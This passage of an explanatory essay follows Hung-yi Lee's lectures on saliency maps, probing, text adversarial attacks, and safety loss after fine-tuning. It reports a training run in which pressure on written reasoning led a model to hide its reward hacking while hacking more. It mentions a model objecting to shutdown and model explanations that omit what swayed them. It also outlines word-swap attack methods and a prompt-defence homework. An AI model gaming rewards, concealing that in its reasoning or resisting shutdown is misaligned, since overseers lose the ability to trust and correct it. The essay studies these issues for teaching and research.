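where $E$ is the original method and each $g_i$ is a fresh draw of noise. Speckle that changes from copy to copy averages out. On Lee's slide, this makes a gazelle easier to pick out. A clearer gazelle is more comfortable to look at, but that alone doesn't make the map more accurate.

Gradient saturation is a more serious problem. Lee gave the example of an elephant's trunk. Once the trunk is long enough to identify the animal, making it longer hardly changes the score, so the gradient for trunk length is near zero even though the network identified the elephant by its trunk. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), which Lee linked, found that saturation was widespread in the networks studied.

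*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives an example equivalent to $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so its gradient is 0 and a saliency map would give $x$ no importance. But $x$ is the only input, and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients deal with this by choosing a baseline $\bar{x}$ that stands for "nothing there", and adding up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

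$$IG(x) = (x-\bar{x})\int_0^1 f'\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)\,d\alpha.$$

With $\bar{x} = 0$ and $x = 2$, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the importance scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls this property completeness.

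The baseline causes trouble of its own. For images it is often solid black, and the formula multiplies by $x - \bar{x}$, so a black pixel always gets a score of zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) shows maps that miss dark objects for this reason. Lee's Pokémon had black backgrounds. Integrated gradients from a black baseline would have given those backgrounds no importance at all, hiding the very thing the cruder map exposed. (The Digimon images might still have given it away.)

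In 2021, Lee gave LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) only a closing slide and two video links. LIME doesn't need gradients. It makes variations of one input, records the black box's outputs, and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to match them as closely as possible. The simple model's weights are the explanation. A linear model can mimic the network near one input even if it is far too weak to replace it everywhere.

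Someone has to choose how near the points should be, and that choice changes the answer. In the earlier example of $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, a line fitted to evenly spread points between 1.5 and 2.5 has a slope of 0, so $x$ looks irrelevant. If the points are spread between 0 and 4 instead, the best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.16. Both lines correctly describe the function over their respective ranges.

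### Do the maps depend on the model?

A saliency map can look right even if it depends little on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the maps. If a method explains what the network learned, its map should change when the learned parameters are gone.

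Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps did not change, however much of the network the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in an image and needs no training.

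Integrated gradients, the remedy on Lee's slide, had mixed results. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had become random, although the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, but the researchers thought an analyst could still mistake the one from integrated gradients for a legitimate map.

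*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the check's outcome depends on the data. Its tests used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so it was clear where a good map should point. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but not the finding that maps of a ruined network can look convincing. Researchers still use the original check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

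An attacker can also target the explanation itself. Lee had a slide on this in 2019, but not in the 2021 deck. The attacker alters the image so that the saliency map changes but the label stays the same. The function $\min(x, 1)$ shows why this is possible. Its gradient is 1 at $x = 0.99$ and 0 at $x = 1.01$, but its output differs by only 0.01 between the two points. A deep network has many places where the gradient changes abruptly like this. Adebayo and colleagues cite two groups, led by Ghorbani and Kindermans, that manipulated saliency maps in this general way. So a plausible map doesn't prove to Lee's lender or court that the model used plausible reasons.

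### Inside the network

Other methods examine the layers between input and output. A layer of 100 neurons produces 100 numbers for each input, and Lee showed how to reduce these to two and plot them. In an example from a speech model, he compared plots of the input sound and the eighth hidden layer, with colours marking the speakers. If points from one speaker cluster at the input but not in the deeper layer, the network has probably discarded the differences between voices. Reducing 100 numbers to two loses a lot of information, so a pattern missing from the plot may still exist in the layer.

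In many language networks, attention weights determine how much each word contributes when the network processes another word, so they seem to offer an easy way to explain its predictions. Lee put two papers with opposing titles on one slide and didn't take a side there. "Attention is not Explanation" argued, among other things, that very different weights can produce nearly the same prediction. "Attention is not not Explanation" replied that another possible explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that whether attention counts as explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation.

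Probing tests whether a layer of a model holds a specific piece of information. Lee's example was BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers at every layer. A researcher freezes BERT, takes the numbers from one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict from them whether a word is a noun or a verb, or whether it names a person or a place. High accuracy on new sentences suggests that the layer holds that information.

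Lee's slide ends with the warning "Be careful about the classifiers you use …". A probing classifier that is too weak or badly trained will miss information that is present. One that is too powerful may learn the grammar on its own from whatever the layer provides, so its accuracy reflects the probe more than BERT. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is available, not that BERT uses it.

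In "What does a network layer hear?", Lee's own group trained a network to turn the hidden layers of a speech recogniser, which converts sound into text, back into sound. In the example on Lee's slide, the input is a recording of John saying "Hi". The sound reconstructed from a deeper layer is still "Hi", but nobody could identify the voice as John's. The recogniser has removed information about the speaker while keeping the word, which makes sense because its task is to produce text.

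The warning about probes applies here too. A network trained to produce speech may add natural-sounding details that the layer did not contain, so what is missing from its output is probably better evidence of what the layer contained than how good the rest sounds.

### What does a "cat" look like?

For global explanations, Lee turned to activation maximization, which searches for an image that excites some part of the network as strongly as possible. The search changes the pixels, as an attack does, but there is no original photograph to stay close to. For a filter, a small pattern detector inside an image network, the search adds up the filter's outputs $a_{ij}$ over all positions in the image:

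$$X^* = \arg\max_X \sum_i \sum_j a_{ij}.$$

The resulting image contains the pattern that the filter detects. One can do the same with the network's final score for a class, $y_i$, for example to find the image that a digit classifier scores highest as a 3. The images found this way look like noise. Lee's slide reads "Can we see digits?" and then "Surprise? Consider adversarial attack!" Students who had seen an attack make a network classify a cat as a starfish had reason to expect noise, since a network can give a high score to an image that means nothing to a person.

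To get something more like a digit, Lee added a term that rewards images for being digit-like:

$$X^* = \arg\max_X \big(y_i + R(X)\big), \qquad R(X) = -\sum_{i,j} X_{ij}.$$

This $R$ penalises bright pixels, because a digit is a few strokes on an empty background. He then showed much more recognisable pictures from other researchers, with the comment "With several regularization terms, and hyperparameter tuning …..". In other words, the researchers adjusted the extra terms until the pictures looked good.

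A generator goes further. One first trains a network $G$ to turn a short list of numbers $z$ into realistic images, then searches over $z$ instead of over pixels:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z y_i\big(G(z)\big), \qquad X^* = G(z^*).$$

The pictures now look like photographs, but $G$ would produce realistic images with any classifier attached, and the classifier only selects among them. The generator replaces the noise with images people prefer to look at, though the noise arguably showed more accurately what the network classifies as a 3.

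### Explanations in words

Newer models can write out their reasoning, which is about as comforting as an explanation can be. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a test of what happens when training puts pressure on that text. The test concerned reward hacking, where a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

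In one small training run that didn't involve a production model, the pressure affected the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, so someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the pressure was probably the cause. This result comes from one small run, and most of the hacks still showed up in the text. But the text became more reassuring while the behaviour got slightly worse, and under Lee's definition of a good explanation, that is indistinguishable from success.

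## What carried over into his teaching on language models?

Attacks on text entered the course in spring 2022, in two classes taught by Cheng-Han Chiang (姜成翰), a teaching assistant. His slides of 29 April list Lee's recordings on attacks and on explainable AI as preparation.

### Attacking a sentence

An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can add 3 to one of them and still have an image. A sentence is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, but an embedding with a little noise added almost never matches another word, so the attacker can't turn it back into text. The attacker has to swap, insert or delete whole words or characters instead. Changing one word in a four-word sentence alters 25% of the words.

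Chiang broke such attacks into four ingredients, following the TextAttack toolkit. His running example was "I highly recommend it", which a sentiment classifier (a model that sorts text into positive and negative) labels positive.

- The goal is what the attacker wants, here a negative label.
- The transformation produces candidates, for instance by replacing "recommend" with "urge", "advocate" or "commend".
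- The constraints rule out candidates that are ungrammatical or mean something else.
- The search method looks for a combination that meets the goal within the constraints.

The constraints are the hard part. One transformation hides "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" and uses BERT to fill the gap, but the possible replacements include "doubt". A classifier that labels "I highly doubt it" negative is right, so the attack has failed. Comparing ordinary word embeddings may not catch the change in meaning, because opposites such as "east" and "west" can lie close together. Chiang showed an adjusted set of embeddings that moves opposites farther apart.

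To decide which word to replace first, an attacker can delete each word in turn and measure how the prediction changes. Deleting "recommend" lowers the probability of "positive" from 1.00 to 0.52, while deleting "highly" lowers it only to 0.95, so the attacker starts with "recommend". The best replacement, "advocate", leaves the probability at 0.53, so the label is still positive. Replacing "highly" with "inordinately" as well turns the label negative. The deletion step is the occlusion method from Lee's explainability lecture.

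Gradients still help an attacker who knows the model's parameters. If $e_w$ is the embedding of the current word and $e_v$ that of a candidate, the loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_w)^\top \nabla_{e_w} L.$$

In a text attack, the attacker can only use the gradient to rank the available replacement words. The ranking may be wrong because the gradient's approximation is best for small steps, and the step from one word to another is often large.

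The finished sentence, "I inordinately advocate it", is odd enough that a reader might wonder whether it is praise. Chiang acknowledged that people may notice these changes even when an attack meets its constraints. Text attacks have no numerical limit, comparable to the perturbation limit in image attacks, that guarantees a sentence keeps its meaning.

Chiang also covered backdoor attacks, which Lee had discussed in his image lecture, and imitation attacks. An imitation attack copies a model, much as an attacker trains a proxy on the outputs of a target model whose internals are hidden.

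### The homework returns

A year later, the assistants combined the two sets of lectures. National Taiwan University's 2023 homework 10 kept the image attack and referred students to both of Lee's 2021 videos, but 3 of its 10 points were now for text. Students had to explain why text is harder to attack than images, name the four ingredients of an attack, and identify them in a published one. The image part also became harder because the strong threshold fell to 0.25 and the boss threshold to 0.10.

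Homework 11 at National Taiwan University covered domain adaptation again. Students received 5,000 labelled colour photographs in ten classes and had to classify 100,000 unlabelled greyscale drawings. The suggested starting point was domain adversarial training. Running the sample code was enough to reach the lowest accuracy threshold, 44.3%, and the highest was 81.1%. Students also plotted the network's features early, midway and late in training, coloured by domain, to see whether the features of photographs and drawings came to overlap.

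### From choosing a label to saying anything

In slides for a class on 1 March 2024, Lee described what language models had changed. He wrote that nobody used to have to worry about AI saying the wrong thing, because a classifier could only choose from fixed options, but now AI can say anything. His examples of what could go wrong were swearing, plagiarism and discrimination.

This somewhat understates the harm classifiers can do. Lee's reasons for wanting explanations included loan and court decisions, where choosing the wrong one of two options can do a lot of harm. But the number of possible failures has certainly grown, and testing has become harder. In the same slides, Lee pointed out that a translation system needs testing only on translation, while people ask a general model for all sorts of things, and two completely different answers to the same request may both be good. So it is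 no longer obvious what "accuracy" would measure.

In May 2024, Lee taught a class on how people can deceive language models. According to National Taiwan University's outline, the class was meant to raise awareness of the problem, not to encourage anyone to try it. The topic resembles the image attacks in his earlier lectures, but the slides do not refer back to them.

### "Just ask"

Lee's teaching on explainable AI is easier to trace because he kept referring back to it. In a lecture on 3 May 2024 about what language models "think", he pointed students to two earlier courses for more on explainability, according to *李宏毅_生成式導論 2024_第11講:大型語言模型在「想」什麼呢*, a viewer's notes on the whole lecture on HackMD.

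Several of the earlier methods were applied to words instead of pixels. To find out why a model put "nice" in its translation of 天氣真好 ("the weather is really nice"), one can hide 好 and see whether "nice" disappears. The homework used gradients to draw saliency maps over the words of a prompt, as aaricis describes in *李宏毅 生成式AI Spring 2024 HW7 Understanding what AI is thinking*. When the model produced "Washington", the word with the highest score was "George". This result is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the method because anyone would have guessed it.

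Lee also returned to attention weights, this time with a practical use for them. According to HackMD, he presented a study of how a model learns from labelled examples in its prompt. In the early layers, information from each example gathers at its label. In the later layers, information from the labels moves to the position where the answer will appear. Knowing this, engineers can skip some of the other attention calculations to speed up the model. That speedup is better evidence for the explanation than how plausible it sounds.

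A more dramatic use of probing was a "lie detector". National Taiwan University's slides for the lecture show a small classifier trained on a model's embeddings of statements such as "the Earth goes round the Sun" and "ice sinks in water" to separate the true ones from the false. The name is an overstatement, because such a probe may show that the embeddings contain information about truth, but a lie also requires the model to output something that conflicts with that information.

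In another example, researchers projected LLaMA's embeddings of city names onto a plane and got something close to a world map. A student, 徐有齊, repeated this with Taiwanese neighbourhoods. The projection from TAIDE, a model trained on more Traditional Chinese text, matched their real positions better than LLaMA's did. Both models were tested on the same task, so the method alone can't account for the difference.

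Two approaches were new since the 2021 lecture. One is to look for the training documents that most influenced an answer. In the study Lee described, a model's objections to being shut down traced back to science fiction. The other is to ask the model why it gave an answer or how confident it is. Lee points out in his slides that language models can talk, so one can "just ask" (「問」就完事了).

According to the notes on HackMD, Lee then warned that the model's explanation may not be trustworthy. He cited research in which a hint in the prompt swayed the model's answer, but the model didn't mention the hint when it gave its reasons. Such an explanation could easily pass his "comfortable" test from 2021, so the warning implies a stricter standard, although the notes don't suggest that he withdrew the earlier one.

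Lee returned to the subject on 14 March 2025, according to National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2025 Spring* (2025). A slide headed 可解釋的機器學習 ("explainable machine learning") links to the older recordings, including the one Chiang had set as preparation, and the next slide links to the "think" lecture. Lee organised the class by scale, covering what one neuron does, then a layer, then a group of neurons, and ended with text the model generates to describe its own thinking.

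His autumn 2025 lecture on the same subject includes methods that depend on the model producing language. A language model normally converts only its last layer into a prediction of the next word. The "logit lens" applies that conversion to every layer, showing how the prediction develops. Patchscopes copies an internal representation from one text into a second prompt for a description of it. In Lee's example, copying the representation of "Professor Hung-yi Lee" into a request for a brief introduction produces "a teacher at National Taiwan University".

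These lectures make a bigger advance by covering how to change representations as well as read them. Researchers look for a direction in a layer that is associated with some behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user, then shift the representation along it and see whether the behaviour changes. This addresses the main weakness of probing, because it tests whether the model uses the information in the layer. A change in behaviour still doesn't prove that the direction affects only that behaviour.

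### Teaching a model Chinese

The third line leads to Lee's own research. His March 2024 slides advised people who wanted a different model to train an open one further, and linked to a study of what can go wrong, *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li and Lee, 2024). Li and Lee started with Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model that had already been through safety training. They trained it on another billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary Traditional Chinese text from news pages and other websites, then compared it with the original.

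| Measure | Original | After Chinese training |
|---|---|---|
| Output in Chinese, given Chinese prompts | 0.95% | 83.50% |
| Toxic output, Chinese prompts | 0.22% | 5.74% |
| Toxic output, English prompts | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Truthfulness score, English | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Knowledge score, English (MMLU) | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| Repeated four-token sequences, Chinese prompts | 10.3% | 55.2% |

The model learned to answer in Chinese and kept its knowledge, but it became less truthful, far more repetitive, and about 26 times as likely to produce toxic output when prompted in Chinese. It still seems to have retained most of its safety training, since the version of Llama 2 without safety training produced toxic output for 24.8% of the Chinese prompts.

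The original model answered nearly all Chinese prompts in English, so its toxicity figure of 0.22% mostly describes English answers. Part of the rise may therefore come from the model now answering in Chinese, which its safety training had hardly covered, rather than from losing safe behavior it had learned. Li and Lee also had to translate the Chinese output into English for an automatic classifier to score, which adds some error.

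They tried simple remedies, such as freezing parts of the network or training only a small add-on. These mostly helped with one goal and hurt the other. With LoRA, a common kind of add-on, only 0.79% of the output was toxic, but just 29% was in Chinese. A higher learning rate raised the Chinese share to 91% but also raised toxic output to 7.97%.

Lee calls this problem catastrophic forgetting, which life-long learning, another of his "advanced topics" from 2022, tries to prevent. It resembles domain shift, because a model that behaved well on one kind of data behaves worse on another, but here the developer changed the model, and Lee does not make the connection himself. *Post-Training & Forgetting*, his National Taiwan University slides from spring 2025, traces the problem back to his group's 2019 work on life-long learning with GPT-2. Lee compared forgetting after further training to brain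 surgery that succeeds while the patient dies.

The 2019 work had found that mixing a little of the old training data, about 5%, into the new was a good remedy. But outsiders don't have the data Meta used to train its chat model. Lee's group had worked around a similar problem by having GPT-2 generate its own practice examples for the old tasks. In 2025 he built on that idea, advising that the model be trained, where possible, on text it generated itself, for instance by keeping its answer to a new question whenever that answer is correct.

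Even harmless data can weaken safety training. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, a study that Lee co-wrote, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors. On a standard set of 520 harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 30.06%. The researchers then averaged the parameters of the original model, $\theta_{base}$, with those of the medical one, $\theta_t$:

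$$\theta_{merged} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{base} + \lambda\,\theta_t.$$

The merged model gave harmful answers to 0.32% of the requests, and its medical score did not fall. On a second set of requests, the rate rose from 1.22% to 38.85% after training and fell to 4.06% after merging.

The 30% is the worst case in the study. The same medical data raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 0.38% to 0.77%, and training Llama on code instead raised its rate to 2.25%. Merging takes little compute and needs no safety data. But Farn and colleagues tested only direct requests, not attempts to trick the model, so their results can't show whether merging also restores resistance to attack.

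### What is left in 2026

No lecture in National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2026 Spring* has attacks, explainability or domain adaptation in its title. Lee's classes cover AI agents, faster text generation, very long inputs, and models that correct or improve themselves. The earlier topics are easier to find in the homework.

Homework 1 reverses the old attack assignment, though its slides do not mention the earlier one. In *ML 2026 Spring HW1 LLM Malicious Instruction Defense* (董, 陳 and 許, 2026), students write instructions that protect a language model from malicious input. The teaching assistants attack the model with 14 tests, four of them hidden. Half the credit for each test is for safety (the model does not produce a forbidden sentence) and half is for utility (it still does its assigned job). A model that refuses everything is safe but loses the utility half, a drawback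 similar to the "side effect" of blurring images.

The hidden tests should reward defences that work on unfamiliar attacks. But each test is worth one point and the total is capped at ten, so a student who passes all ten visible tests already has full marks.

Homework 5 is entirely about forgetting. The 2025 version was called "Fine-tuning leads to Forgetting", and the 2026 one is "Finetuning without Forgetting". Homework 7 is on model merging, the technique that Farn and colleagues used. Homework 6, on model editing, is the closest to his explainable AI teaching. Model editing changes particular things a model has learned without retraining all of it, and Lee had cited a survey of that research in his 2024 lecture on what models "think". The homework list does not include adapting an image classifier to a new domain, which was the subject of homework 11 three years earlier.
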